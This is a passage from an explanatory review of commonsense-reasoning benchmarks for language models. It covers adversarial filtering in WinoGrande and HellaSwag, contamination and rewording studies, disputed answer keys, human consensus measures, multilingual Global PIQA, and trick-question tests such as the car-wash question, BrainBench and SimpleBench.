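On average, about 50 of the 64 classifiers make a prediction for each item. If 45 of the 50 are right, the item scores 0.9, and if 30 are right, it scores 0.6. Each round removed the 500 highest-scoring items, provided they scored at least 0.75, and the process ended when fewer than 500 qualified. This left 12,282 items.

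One of the removed items is about a monkey that loved playing with balls but ignored blocks because it found the (blank) exciting. Sakaguchi and colleagues explain that "loved" and "exciting" are both positive, and a classifier can learn to match words this way without understanding the sentence. But a person might also choose "balls" because animals like toys that excite them. AFLite measures only how predictable an answer is, so it may remove some good tests of everyday knowledge along with the artifacts.

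Filtering guarantees only that the remaining items are hard for the kind of classifier used as the filter, when trained on a similar amount of data. RoBERTa itself scored no better than chance on WinoGrande after fine-tuning on the 9,248 training items that AFLite kept, but it reached 79.1% when the training set also included the items that AFLite had removed.

BERT did well on SWAG because it could detect much more than SWAG's filter, which used simple features such as sentence length and common words. BERT still scored 74.8% when it saw only the endings, and 60.4% when the words in each ending were also shuffled. Zellers and colleagues then used BERT to filter the same type of endings, but its accuracy never fell below about 75%, because the older language model's endings were too easy to distinguish from human writing. For HellaSwag they therefore used a better model to write the endings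 and BERT-large to filter them. On the WikiHow passages, before any human checks, BERT-large scored 63% when the filter was a smaller version of BERT and about 41% when the filter was BERT-large itself.

Human checks also widen the gap between people and models, by raising human scores. On HellaSwag's video captions, people initially chose the right ending only 60% of the time, partly because some of the wrong endings that BERT failed to detect were realistic. After workers helped replace such endings and the researchers kept the items with the highest agreement, people scored 94%. WinoGrande includes only questions that at least two of the three workers who checked them answered correctly. So part of the difference between people and models in the table of early scores comes from removing items that were easy for models and items that were hard for people. BERT's 47.3% on HellaSwag therefore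 does not mean that it would misjudge half of all everyday situations.

People can also take the place of the filter, as in CODAH, a benchmark of questions that people wrote to fool a trained model. CommonsenseQA did not use a model to select its questions, so in this respect it is better evidence of a real gap. It did drop questions that neither of two human checkers could answer.

### Right answers without the question

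Gopher scored 57% on HellaSwag without seeing how the stories began (see the section on probes). Chizhov and colleagues ran a similar test on ten newer models and found that removing the question left an average of 68% of their answers unchanged. Replacing it with the filler text "Lorem ipsum" gave similar results.

The 68% figure includes wrong answers that stayed the same, and a model that can guess an answer from the options may still have used the question when it was there. The figure therefore does not show that the models ignored the question in two thirds of cases. A better measure is how often the question corrects a wrong guess. Qwen 2.5 32B scored 70% without the question and 92% with it. In the detailed results, seeing the question corrected about 83% of its wrong guesses. With log-probability scoring, the figure was about 62% for the same model and 37% for the much smaller Llama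 3.2 1B. Choosing again at random would correct about 25%. Larger models therefore make considerable use of the question, but most HellaSwag items are poor evidence of this because models can answer them from the endings alone.

Many items also have other flaws. Chizhov and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to check all 10,042 items in HellaSwag's public validation set. Its answer differed from the answer key on 3.7% of them. It rated every ending implausible in 4.1%, and at least one other ending as good as the correct one in 21.1%. It also marked 39.7% of the questions as ungrammatical, including nearly all the video captions, so the check was probably strict. Edwin Chen had earlier estimated from a sample of 300 items that 36% contained errors.

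The 21.1% figure may be too high. If that many items really had two equally good answers, a model that guessed between them and got every other item right would miss about 10% of all items. Yet Qwen missed only 8%, and the majority answer of five people was wrong on fewer than 5%. Either Claude rated the wrong endings too highly, or some other feature of the right endings, perhaps their style, makes them easier to pick.

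Chizhov and colleagues removed the flawed items from HellaSwag to make GoldenSwag, which has 1,525 questions. They also removed items whose endings differed greatly in length and items that at least seven of the ten models had answered correctly without the question. Small models scored lower on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag, while larger ones scored higher. Without the question, the small models fell below 25%, but this was partly inevitable because the researchers had removed the items that most of the models answered correctly that way. A new model might still answer correctly by using other clues in the endings.

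Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Back to Square One*, looked for similar clues in Winograd schemas. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on WinoGrande and tested it on sentences with parts missing. One version removed the two nouns, and another kept only the part with the pronoun, such as "because it is too large". The model still had to choose between the trophy and the suitcase. They also gave credit for twins only if the model got both right, which lowers the expected score from guessing to 25%.

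| Benchmark | Text shown | Single sentences | Both twins right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winograd schemas | whole sentence | 89.7 | 79.4 |
| Winograd schemas | nouns removed | 60.7 | 40.4 |
| Winograd schemas | only the part with the pronoun | 64.9 | 33.9 |
| WinoGrande | whole sentence | 71.5 | 58.5 |
| WinoGrande | nouns removed | 53.1 | 31.1 |
| WinoGrande | only the part with the pronoun | 53.1 | 22.3 |

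*Accuracy in per cent.*

The Winograd schemas contain artifacts, since the model did better than chance on sentences that should be impossible to resolve. WinoGrande has far fewer of these artifacts, which suggests that its filtering and human checks worked.

RoBERTa solved both twins in 79.4% of the Winograd pairs. Its score on single sentences was 89.7%, so it must have got exactly one twin right in nearly all the remaining pairs, for which ordinary scoring gives half credit. The right noun is different in each twin, so in these pairs RoBERTa chose the same noun both times, as if the change from "large" to "small" made no difference.

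Elazar and colleagues then tested BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, a related model, without fine-tuning. The models had to choose between "large" and "small" to complete "because the trophy is too (blank)", and likewise for the suitcase. When they got credit only for completing both twin sentences correctly, they did no better than chance. The researchers concluded that most of the progress on Winograd schemas had come from training on similar questions rather than from knowledge gained in pretraining. That conclusion was reasonable for those models, but it doesn't extend to much larger ones. Gopher later scored 71.1% on WinoGrande without fine-tuning, although that test scored each twin separately.

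### Rewording and contamination

Models may also have seen the test questions during training, which is called contamination. This is a serious problem for the Winograd schemas. Gevers and colleagues report that 58.2% of them appear in RedPajama, a public collection of training text. Contamination is less of a problem for WinoGrande. They found 22 of its validation items in an early version of RedPajama, mostly quoted in academic papers, and none in The Pile, another large collection.

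To test whether models depended on the original wording, Gevers and colleagues rewrote WinoGrande's validation items so that the blank came last. For the trophy, such a version might be "The trophy doesn't fit into the suitcase, and the one that is too large is the (blank)". Language models wrote drafts, the researchers chose the best of them and corrected 433 by hand, and they left out 82 items that were faulty to begin with. They also rewrote 100 Winograd schemas. All 18 models did worse on the new versions of WinoGrande. Here are the results for some of them:

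| Model | WinoGrande, original | WinoGrande, reworded | Winograd, original | Winograd, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 70B | 78 | 70 | 88 | 66 |
| LLaMA 1 65B | 77 | 67 | 91 | 68 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 74 | 68 | 86 | 58 |
| OPT 66B | 69 | 58 | 82 | 58 |
| Pythia 12B | 63 | 52 | 79 | 49 |

*Accuracy in per cent.*

Memorisation can't explain much of the drop on WinoGrande. Pythia 12B lost 11 points even though its training data, The Pile, contains none of these items. LLaMA 1 was trained on text similar to RedPajama, but it did not do significantly better on the 22 items found in RedPajama than on the others, although 22 items are too few to detect a small effect. The larger drops on the Winograd schemas could come from memorisation or from artifacts that the rewording removed. Each of those scores is based on only 100 items, so its margin of error is up to ten points.

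The drop on WinoGrande is harder to interpret because the scoring changed along with the wording. For the original sentences, Gevers and colleagues put each noun in the blank and compared the log-probabilities of the words that followed, such as "is too large". Those words are the same for both nouns, so how common they are doesn't affect the comparison. For the reworded sentences, they compared the log-probabilities of the nouns themselves, which they consider a more direct measure of the model's choice. But this gives a common noun an advantage whatever the sentence is about, as with "knife" and "ladle" in the section on probes. The correction described there would help to show how much of the drop comes from the scoring.

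### Predicting scores on other tasks

A flawed benchmark could still be useful if models that do well on it also do well on other tasks that need everyday knowledge. Gevers and Daelemans tested this in the study of 23 models mentioned earlier. The models are all open-weight, meaning that anyone can download their parameters, and they came from six families and had between 1 and 72 billion parameters. Gevers and Daelemans tested each model on WinoGrande, HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQa, and on a revised version of each. The revised versions were WinoWhat (the reworded WinoGrande), GoldenSwag (a revised HellaSwag), a reworded PIQA, and Social IQa without its problematic items.

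The models also took eight other tasks, which Gevers and Daelemans call downstream tasks. The last column of this table shows whether benchmark scores helped to predict how a new family of models would do:

| Task | Items | Did benchmark scores help? |
|---|---|---|
| False Beliefs (what someone wrongly believes) | 192 | yes |
| TRIP (whether a series of physical events makes sense) | 100 | yes |
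| Presupposition (what a sentence takes for granted) | 201 | yes, but less |
| Implicature (what a sentence suggests without stating) | 121 | on one of two measures |
| Indirect Requests (such as hinting that a window should be shut) | 64 | on one of two measures |
| TimeDial (times and durations in conversation) | 60 | yes, on the one measure used |
| SARC7 (types of sarcasm) | 100 | no |
| CEI (what a speaker feels) | 31 | no |

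Most of the revised benchmarks ranked the models in nearly the same order as the originals. WinoWhat was the exception, but its ranking did not predict performance on other tasks better. Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.88 between WinoGrande and False Beliefs but only 0.35 between WinoWhat and False Beliefs. None of the other revisions predicted performance on the eight tasks reliably better than its original did, though removing bad items may still be worthwhile.

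Even the original benchmarks were a poor guide to choosing a model. When tasks were scored by accuracy, a model's rank on a benchmark typically differed from its rank on a task by about six places. Two unrelated rankings of 23 models would differ by an average of 7.7 places. On average, only about one of the top three models on a benchmark was also in the top three on a task.

A correlation might also arise because better models do better at everything. To check this, Gevers and Daelemans adjusted for each model's size, its family, and its scores on three tests of other abilities (grammar, mathematics and logic, and advanced science). After this adjustment and a correction for the number of comparisons, none of the correlations was statistically significant. But 23 models are very few for an analysis with so many adjustments, so it could easily have missed a moderate connection.

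The results in the table come from a different analysis. The researchers fitted a formula to five families of models, used it to predict the scores of the sixth, and repeated this for each family. They measured the quality of the predictions by

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_i (y_i-\hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}$$

where $y_i$ is a model's actual score, $\hat{y}_i$ is the predicted score and $\bar{y}$ is the average of all the models. A perfect prediction gives 1, and a negative value means that predicting the average every time would have been better. For accuracy on False Beliefs, size and the three other tests gave an $R^2$ of about −0.28. Adding commonsense benchmarks raised it to 0.48. For TRIP, it rose from 0.04 to 0.45. These are the best results from several combinations of benchmarks, so they are probably somewhat optimistic, but they are large enough to suggest that the benchmarks do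 contain extra information about these two tasks.

Gevers and Daelemans suggest that False Beliefs and TRIP were easier to predict because they most resemble the benchmarks. In both tasks, a model chooses the option that fits a described situation, whereas implicatures and indirect requests depend more on what a speaker intends.

The weak results for other tasks may be partly due to small numbers of items. With 31 items, as in CEI, a model whose true accuracy is 50% could easily score 41% or 59% by luck. Random errors make rankings less stable and lower the correlations, even if the underlying abilities are closely related. The study therefore gives better evidence that benchmarks predict scores on False Beliefs and TRIP than that they fail to predict scores on sarcasm or emotion tasks.

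The study also leaves out the strongest models, since the newest ones it tested are from 2024. The researchers scored every answer by log-probability to treat all the models alike, so no model could reason in writing first. People mostly use current models differently, and the relationship between benchmarks and other tasks could be different in that kind of use.

### How much of the progress is real

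Despite these problems, the rise in scores probably reflects real progress. Tests of Gopher and smaller models in the same family showed that larger models gain more from seeing the question, so artifacts alone can't explain the rise. Larger models also did better on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag. They would be expected to do worse if they had relied mainly on the flaws that GoldenSwag removed.

Some evidence suggests that learning carries over between benchmarks. Fine-tuning RoBERTa on WinoGrande before COPA, a test of causes and effects, raised its COPA score from 86.4% to 90.6%. COPA's questions are quite different from WinoGrande's, so the model may have learned something about everyday life. But Sakaguchi and colleagues warned that the two benchmarks might share artifacts.

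High scores would be less impressive if they came from fine-tuning. *PIQA* (2019), the paper that introduced the benchmark, predicted that researchers might match human scores by fine-tuning heavily on similar questions, and described this as beside the point. The later scores of GPT-4 and Qwen are better evidence of general ability because they didn't depend on separate fine-tuning for each benchmark. However, Gevers and colleagues note that developers may have included benchmark questions in the models' later training.

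The progress may not be specific to common sense, though. Models have improved at almost everything since 2019, and the adjusted correlations in Gevers and Daelemans's study don't clearly show that commonsense benchmarks measure something separate. A rise from 47% to 92% on HellaSwag is strong evidence that models have become better at understanding everyday text, but weak evidence about any particular kind of everyday knowledge.

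Small differences between high scores are weak evidence that one model is better than another. Gevers and Daelemans found little reason to trust a benchmark's top three, even among models that varied greatly in size and quality. The best models' scores are closer together. Claude disputed the answer key on 3.7% of HellaSwag items, a larger share than a two-point lead represents. Claude may be wrong about some of those items, and people may also disagree about others.

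## Comparing models with what people agree on

An answer key for a test of common sense is fair only if nearly everyone would choose the same answers. In *A framework for quantifying individual and collective common sense* (2024), Mark Whiting and Duncan Watts measured how much people agree and found much less agreement than the term "common sense" suggests.

### How common is common sense?

Whiting and Watts collected 4,407 short English statements. Some came from ConceptNet and ATOMIC, another database of everyday knowledge. Others came from news stories, political campaign emails and books of aphorisms, and people recruited online wrote the rest. Then 2,046 US residents each rated 50 randomly chosen statements, which gave about 23 ratings per statement. For each statement, they answered whether they agreed with it and whether they thought most other people would. Whiting and Watts included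 the second question because people can rely on a shared belief only if they know that others share it.

If $d$ is the share of raters who agree with a statement, and $a$ is the share who correctly predict the majority's view, the statement's consensus $c$ and overall score $m$ are

$$c=2\,|d-0.5|,\qquad m=\sqrt{c\times a}$$

*A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (Nguyen, Watts and Whiting, 2025) gives the example "Experience is imperative to run a country". Of 22 raters, 19 agreed with the statement and 21 expected most others to agree. The share who agreed, $d$, is therefore 0.86, the consensus, $c$, is 0.73, and the share who correctly predicted the majority view, $a$, is 0.95, which gives a score of 0.83. Only 12 of 21 raters agreed that "Eighty percent of success is showing up". Its consensus is 0.14, so its score could not exceed 0.38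 even if every rater had predicted the majority view.

Each person also gets a score, which is the geometric mean of how often their own view matches the majority's and how often they correctly predict the majority's view. Someone who matches the majority on 40 of 50 statements and correctly predicts its view on 45 gets a score of $\sqrt{0.8\times0.9}$, or about 0.85.

On a scale of 0 to 100, statements about facts scored an average of 9.4 points higher than opinions, and plainly worded statements about the physical world also scored high. But even high-scoring statements don't form a large body of shared belief. If 90% of people agreed with each of 50 statements, and their disagreements were independent, only about one person in 200 would agree with all 50.

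Whiting and Watts measured what a group has in common by finding the largest sets of people who all share the same set of beliefs. For example, if six out of ten people share the same three out of ten beliefs, 60% of the people have 30% of the beliefs in common. Requiring more people to agree leaves fewer shared beliefs. In their data, at most a small fraction of people agreed on more than a small fraction of the statements. The choice of statements partly explains this, since raters classified nearly two thirds of them as opinions.

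### Models as survey respondents

Nguyen and colleagues gave the same survey to 35 language models, most of them from 2023 and 2024. Each model answered "yes" or "no" without first writing out its reasoning. To compare a model with a person, the researchers scored both on the 50 statements that the person had rated.

Of the 35 models, 25 ranked below the median person. The best, Mixtral-8x22B, scored higher than 64.5% of people, while Claude 3 Opus scored higher than only about a third. Flan-T5-XXL scored 80.4 out of 100, almost the same as GPT-4 (80.6), which is much newer and larger. Within a model family, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a score about 9 points higher.

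A model can rank low in this survey and still have everyday knowledge. Claude 3 Opus disagreed with the statement about showing up, but correctly predicted that most people would agree. It lost credit for an opinion that 43% of the raters shared. The majority on that statement is also uncertain, because if 57% of the population agrees, a new group of 21 raters would produce the opposite majority about a quarter of the time.

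Almost all the models scored higher when the researchers counted only facts or statements about the physical world. The full score therefore depends heavily on whether a model shares the opinions of Americans who do paid tasks online. People had a small advantage because their own votes helped decide the majority, but the results were similar under a scoring method designed to deal with this.

In a second comparison, the researchers treated each model as an imaginary population. If a model gave "yes" a probability of 70%, they counted that as 70% of the population agreeing. They calculated a score for each statement and compared it with the score from real people. The highest correlation was 0.43, and GPT-4o's was 0.13. The scores from two random halves of the people had a correlation of 0.60.

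The gap between models and people is probably wider than these figures suggest. Each half had only about 12 raters per statement, so chance differences affected both sides of the comparison. The models' scores were compared with those of the full group, which are more reliable. By a standard formula for test reliability, a model that matched the population perfectly should reach a correlation of roughly

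$$\sqrt{\frac{2\times0.60}{1+0.60}}\approx0.87$$

But much of this gap may have little to do with common sense. Chat models often give "yes" or "no" a probability close to 100%. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 99% on a statement that 86% of people accept, it matches the majority view, yet its consensus score is 0.98 while the human score is 0.72. The low correlations are therefore only weak evidence about what the models know, though they are good evidence that these probabilities are a poor substitute for an opinion poll.

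### Answer keys that people dispute

Benchmarks mostly avoid aphorisms and political opinions, so their answers should be less controversial. Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2024) checked this in *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning*, using 125 questions each from Social IQa and CommonsenseQA. Five people rated the plausibility of each answer from 1 to 5 without seeing the other options. In 22.4% of the questions, the answer with the highest average rating differed from the answer key.

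One of these questions is how Ash will feel after retaking a failed test and doing better. The raters gave "proud" 4.8, "relieved" 4.2 and "accomplished" 3.6. All three answers are sensible, and "proud" is not the official one.

With only five ratings per answer, chance could reverse the order of two close options. But when Palta and colleagues inspected the disputed questions, they found that most had a real flaw, usually ambiguity or an answer that didn't fit the question. Most of the undisputed questions they checked had no obvious problem. They also showed other people the complete questions and compared these people's majority choice with GPT-4's:

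| Questions | GPT-4 | Majority of people |
|---|---|---|
| Social IQa, disputed | 53.8 | 71.2 |
| Social IQa, others | 89.9 | 94.4 |
| CommonsenseQA, disputed | 59.3 | 70.4 |
| CommonsenseQA, others | 92.0 | 92.6 |

*Agreement with the answer key, in per cent.*

An automatic check in *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) is consistent with this. GPT-4o-mini flagged unclear questions or options in 18.4% of CommonsenseQA items, compared with 2.8% in MMLU, which tests academic subjects. The flagged items are only candidates for human review, but the difference suggests that clear questions are harder to write about everyday life than about academic subjects.

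Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues (2024), in *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning*, studied 2,000 sentences from a benchmark called ComVE. Five online workers judged whether each sentence was plausible. The researchers then tested ChatGPT on 100 sentences from each level of agreement. The third column of this table is a calculation of what would happen if people really agreed on every sentence but each made a careless mistake 10% of the time:

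| Workers' votes | Share of sentences | Expected from careless mistakes | ChatGPT, against the majority | ChatGPT, against the original key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 62 | 59 | 95 | 95 |
| 4 to 1 | 25 | 33 | 90 | 86 |
| 3 to 2 | 13 | 8 | 70 | 76 |

*All figures are percentages.*

Carelessness could explain much of the disagreement, although there were more close votes than carelessness alone would produce. The test format probably contributed too. ComVE's sentences come in pairs, such as "He drinks milk" and "He drinks apple", and the original task is to choose the more plausible one. Kejriwal and colleagues showed each sentence alone, which makes a merely unusual sentence harder to judge.

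### How many errors are disagreements?

These results allow a rough estimate of how many of a model's errors reflect disagreement among people. The percentages for GPT-4 correspond to 39 errors on 230 questions, including 23 errors on the 53 disputed questions. If GPT-4 had the same error rate on the disputed questions as on the others, it would have made about 5 errors on them, so the problems with these questions may account for around 18 of the 39 errors, or just under half.

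That is probably too generous to GPT-4. People's majority answer matched the key on about 71% of the disputed questions, compared with 57% for GPT-4, so some of GPT-4's errors there were likely real. But the majority answer differed from the key on 12% of all 230 questions, so a model that always gave the majority answer would have scored only 88%.

The estimate is higher for ChatGPT. After adjusting for how common each level of agreement was, about two fifths of its disagreements with the majority were on sentences that split the workers three to two, and another quarter were on sentences with one dissenter. On those sentences, it sided with the majority more often than the average worker did. Overall, it agreed with the majority about 91% of the time, compared with 90% for the average worker.

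The remaining third of ChatGPT's errors are much harder to excuse, because all five workers agreed. These are the errors a commonsense test is meant to find, but there were only five in a sample of 100, so the true share could be quite different. Trick questions also need to be checked for agreement, since an answer that seems obvious to whoever wrote them may not be obvious to other people.

So disagreement and faulty questions might explain at most half to two thirds of these older models' errors. The share could be larger for current models if they have stopped making most clear mistakes. This happened with word senses, where expert review removed most of GPT-5.5's apparent errors, but there is no similar estimate for current models on these benchmarks.

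### Knowledge that is common in one place

People may also disagree because they live in different places. Nearly all the raters in these studies were in the United States or worked in English, and a benchmark translated from English keeps the original's assumptions about food, housing and customs. For *Global PIQA* (2025), researchers from 65 countries instead wrote questions about everyday life in their own languages, using PIQA's two-option format.

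The first version covered 116 language varieties. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 91.7%. The best score was 95.6% for the languages of Western Europe but 80.2% for those of sub-Saharan Africa. These figures don't show whether models lacked local knowledge or had trouble with the languages themselves.

An expanded version from 2026 covers 141 varieties and has two parts that help separate these explanations. The local part has 100 questions per variety, over half of which mention local foods, customs or other things specific to a culture. An invented example in this style might ask a Finnish speaker whether to make steam in a sauna by throwing water on the hot stones or on the benches. Many of the local questions can be answered without special knowledge, even when they mention a local dish.

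The translated part has about 100 questions with four options each. The researchers wrote them in English, avoided cultural references, and had native speakers correct machine translations into 131 language varieties. They dropped a question about melting and dissolving sugar because at least 25 of the varieties use the same verb for both. They also removed two questions about compass directions from the Ekpeye set because Ekpeye, a Nigerian language, has no words for north, south, east or west.

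The researchers tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, among other models, and some of them averaged over 90% on both parts. Averages were lower for languages with little digital text. Gemma 4 31B, the best open-weight model in the study, scored 91.0% on translated questions in high-resource languages and 75.0% in low-resource ones. In a few languages, even the best score from any model was poor:

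| Language | Local questions | Translated questions |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau Malagasy | 76 | 95 |
| Lingala | 72 | 92 |
| Urhobo | 89 | 66 |
| Isoko | 96 | 60 |
| Idoma | 75 | 37 |
| Ekpeye | 65 | 33 |

*Accuracy in per cent. Random guessing would score 25 on translated questions and 50 on local ones.*

For Lingala and Malagasy, the models clearly understood the language but did much worse on local questions, which suggests that they lack local knowledge. The gap is wider than it looks, because guessing correctly is easier with two options than with four. If a model guesses at random when it can't answer a question, 92% with four options means it could answer 89% of the questions, while 72% with two options means it could answer only 44%.

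Flawed questions could still explain part of that gap. Fifteen people averaged 95% on local questions in 12 language varieties, but those varieties did not include Lingala or Malagasy. A later review found that 22 of the Malayalam questions made no sense, and their authors replaced them. *Global PIQA* therefore gives good evidence that models handle everyday questions well in many languages, but only moderate evidence about how much local knowledge they lack in a particular language.

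The low scores on translated questions are much harder to attribute to disagreement, because native speakers confirmed that the answers were still correct in their languages. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered all of these questions correctly in English but only 32% of them in Ekpeye, so it had the everyday knowledge but failed to apply it to most of the questions in Ekpeye.

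## Short questions written to trip current models

Models also fail to apply everyday knowledge to questions in plain English. In February 2026, a question about whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash spread on social media because many chat assistants got it wrong. Such questions are short and need no specialist knowledge, but contain a detail that suggests the wrong answer. Several tests now consist entirely of these questions. The best models of late 2026 answer most of them correctly, though not every time.

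### The car-wash question

The distance to the car wash varies between versions of the question, but the answer is always to drive, because the car has to be there. IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* quotes a model that recommended walking because starting the car and finding a parking spot would take longer. Sceptics saw such answers as confirmation that AI is not very intelligent. Others blamed users for giving too little information.

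Wunderlich tested 53 models on the 50-metre version for Opper, a company that gives developers access to many models through one service. Each model had to choose "drive" or "walk" and give its reasoning, with no other instructions. On the first run, 11 models chose "drive". Wunderlich then ran the question ten more times on every model:

| Right answers in ten runs | Models | Examples |
|---|---|---|
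| 10 | 5 | Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, Grok-4 |
| 7 or 8 | 3 | GLM-5, Grok-4-1 Reasoning, GPT-5 |
| 1 to 6 | 12 | GLM-4.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek v3.2 |
| 0 | 33 | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o |

The models answered correctly in 106 of the 530 repeat runs, or 20%, compared with 21% on the first run. Wunderlich describes the second set of results as worse, but only the standard had become stricter. The repeats mainly show that one run is a poor guide to how well a particular model performs. Perplexity's Sonar was right the first time and then wrong in all ten repeats, while GLM-4.7 was wrong the first time and then right in six of ten. Even ten runs can mislead, because a model that answers correctly 90% of the time has a 35% chance of getting all ten right.

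Nearly all the wrong answers gave the same reasons: 50 metres is a short distance, and walking saves fuel and is better for the environment. Claude Opus 4.5 suggested walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it, although the car would still be at home.

Some right answers came with bad reasons. Sonar answered that driving 50 metres would pollute less than walking, because walking burns calories and producing food takes energy. In the ten later runs, it gave the same reasoning but told the user to walk. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small and fairly old model, was right every time, while the larger and newer Gemini 2.5 Pro was right four times out of ten. The small model may have interpreted the question correctly, or it may favour driving regardless of the question. Only a paired version in which walking is the right answer could show which.

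This was a company's informal test of one question in one wording, published on a page that also promotes the company's products. It is good evidence that many leading models got this question wrong in early 2026, but little evidence of how often they make this kind of mistake.

### Whether the question is fair

Rapidata, a company that collects people's judgements, put the same question and two options to 10,000 people, and 71.5% chose "drive", far fewer than Wunderlich had expected. Wunderlich writes that people did better than 48 of the 53 models, but the ten-run results give 46, because the other seven models were right at least eight times.

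Some people probably clicked without reading, but this is unlikely to explain the whole result. For it to do so, 57% of the participants would have had to choose at random while everyone else chose "drive". Many people probably either were misled by the short distance themselves or understood the question differently. The participants' answers score only 0.43 on the consensus scale from the previous section, where 0 is an even split and 1 is complete agreement.

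Walking would make sense if the car were already at the car wash or the owner wanted to check the queue first, but the question mentions neither and gives washing the car as the purpose of the trip. The models that chose "walk" didn't cite these possibilities either, and gave distance and fuel as their reasons. If those were the real reasons, the question's ambiguity may excuse only some of the people who chose "walk", and not the models.

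Some social media users thought an assistant should ask why the person is going to the car wash. Chris Hay, a scientist at IBM, replied that this "would get annoying really quickly". Hay's colleague Marina Danilevsky agreed that nobody wants constant questions, but pointed out that people also get angry when a model jumps to conclusions. In an ordinary chat, a model could avoid both problems by answering "Drive, unless the car is already there", but Opper's format allowed only two options.

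Wunderlich also compares GPT-5, which was right in seven runs out of ten, with the 71.5% of people who chose "drive". The numbers are similar, but they measure different things. GPT-5's answer to the same question varied between runs. Each person answered only once, so 71.5% of them may always choose "drive" and the rest may always choose "walk".

### Larger sets of trick questions

*BrainBench*, from March 2026, extends the idea to 100 questions in 20 categories, each category designed around a particular mistake. Here are four of them:

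| Category | Example | Right answer | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden physical constraint | My boat needs repairs at a dock 100 metres along the shore. Should I walk or sail? | sail | 40.0 |
| Wrong vantage point | I want to check the back of my haircut. Should I look in the mirror in front of me or ask a friend? | ask a friend | 40.0 |
| Broken device | My internet is down. Should I google the problem or call the provider? | call | 60.8 |
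| Fast growth | Lily pads double in area every day and cover a pond on day 30. When did they cover half of it? | day 29 | 95.0 |

*Accuracy in per cent, averaged over eight models. The haircut and lily pad questions are illustrations, not items from the test.*

Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking scored highest, at 80.3%. The other three Claude versions scored between 74.3% and 77.3%, GPT-5.4 scored 70.7%, and GPT-4o, a model from 2024, scored 39.7%. GPT-4o got every answer wrong in both of the hardest categories. Guessing at random between walking and sailing would give the right answer half the time, so a score of zero suggests that something in the questions consistently steered the model towards the wrong option.

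Claude Opus 4.6 answered the car-wash question correctly in all ten of Opper's runs, but without extended thinking it scored only 73% on hidden physical constraints in *BrainBench*. A model that gets the car-wash question right can therefore still fail similar questions.

The category scores are imprecise because each category has only five questions. *BrainBench* describes ten runs per question, but its results table reports 300 answers per model, or three runs of 100 questions. A model's score in a category would then come from 15 answers to five questions, and a single faulty question could change it by 20 points.

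*BrainBench* also has no formal human baseline. Its questions are meant to be easy enough for an average adult to answer within seconds. The answers from Rapidata's participants show that assuming this is risky, particularly for questions modelled on the car wash. All eight models answered the same three questions incorrectly on every attempt. Without human answers, it is impossible to know whether the models share a blind spot or the questions are flawed.

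The English wording is probably not the main cause of the errors, since average accuracy was 66.6% in English and 64.0% in Chinese. Claude Opus 4.6 without extended thinking scored 6 points higher in Chinese than in English, and its Chinese score was the highest of any model in either language.

SimpleBench has a human baseline, though a small one. It covers space and time, social situations, and trick questions. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*, it has 213 questions with six options each, and a model's score is its average over five runs. In an invented question in this style, Nora floats six paper boats in a bath, pulls out the plug, and comes back an hour later to add two more. How many boats are floating? The answer is zero because the bath has drained, though adding the numbers gives eight.

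When SimpleBench came out in 2024, people were far ahead. The best scores have since risen quickly:

| Date | Best model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, first 13 models | o1-preview | 41.7 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 76.4 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 81.9 |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 86.6 |

*Accuracy in per cent. Random guessing would score 16.7, and the human baseline is 83.7.*

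SimpleBench's website has crossed out its claim that people outperform every tested model, including Claude Fable at 81.9%. Doroshenko's *AI Benchmark Digest* for June 2026 listed that score as a new first place, 2.3 points ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro. By 8 September, two models had passed the human baseline. Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026), which recorded the official leaderboard that day, lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 86.6% and GPT-6 Astra Pro at 86.5%, with the standard GPT-6 Astra just below the baseline at 83.6%. These are the latest leading scores on record, but newer models such as GPT-6.2 Astra may have done better since.

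The human baseline is too rough to show exactly when models overtook people. According to Tabbit, nine native English speakers with at least high-school mathematics each answered 25 random questions. With about 225 answers, the margin of error from chance alone is about 5 points either way, and differences between people widen it. So a lead of 3 points over these nine people is close to a tie. The rise from 41.7% to 86.6% is much too large to be due to chance.

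The SimpleBench prompt may also help the models. It describes the model as an expert at reasoning that always picks "the most realistic answer", and usually includes an instruction to think step by step. A person who asks about a car wash gives no such hint to look for a catch, so SimpleBench scores may overstate how well models do in ordinary conversation.

### How much extended thinking helps

Hay told IBM that the models that failed the car-wash question were usually small or had "thinking" switched off. Opper's results only partly support this. Grok-4-1 was right eight times out of ten with reasoning and never without it. But Kimi K2 Thinking was right only twice, Sonar Reasoning Pro was never right, and the small Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite was always right. Wunderlich used each provider's default settings, so some of the large models that failed may have used little or no extended thinking.

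*BrainBench* compares two models with and without extended thinking on the same questions. With extended thinking, GPT-5.4 scored 3.3 points higher and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 3.0 points higher, which is ten and nine more right answers out of 300. With only 100 different questions, differences this small could easily be due to chance.

The effect varied much more by category. Extended thinking raised scores by 27 to 33 points on questions about a speaker's implied meaning, such as recognising a request or sarcasm. GPT-5.4's score on physics misconceptions fell by 27 points. *BrainBench* calls this pattern the overthinking paradox and suggests that a model can reason its way from a correct first answer to a wrong one. That may happen, but if each category score is based on 15 answers, a 27-point fall means four fewer correct answers. On hidden physical constraints, extended thinking gave GPT-5.4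 two more correct answers and Claude Opus 4.6 one fewer, so the test doesn't show whether it helps with questions like the car wash.

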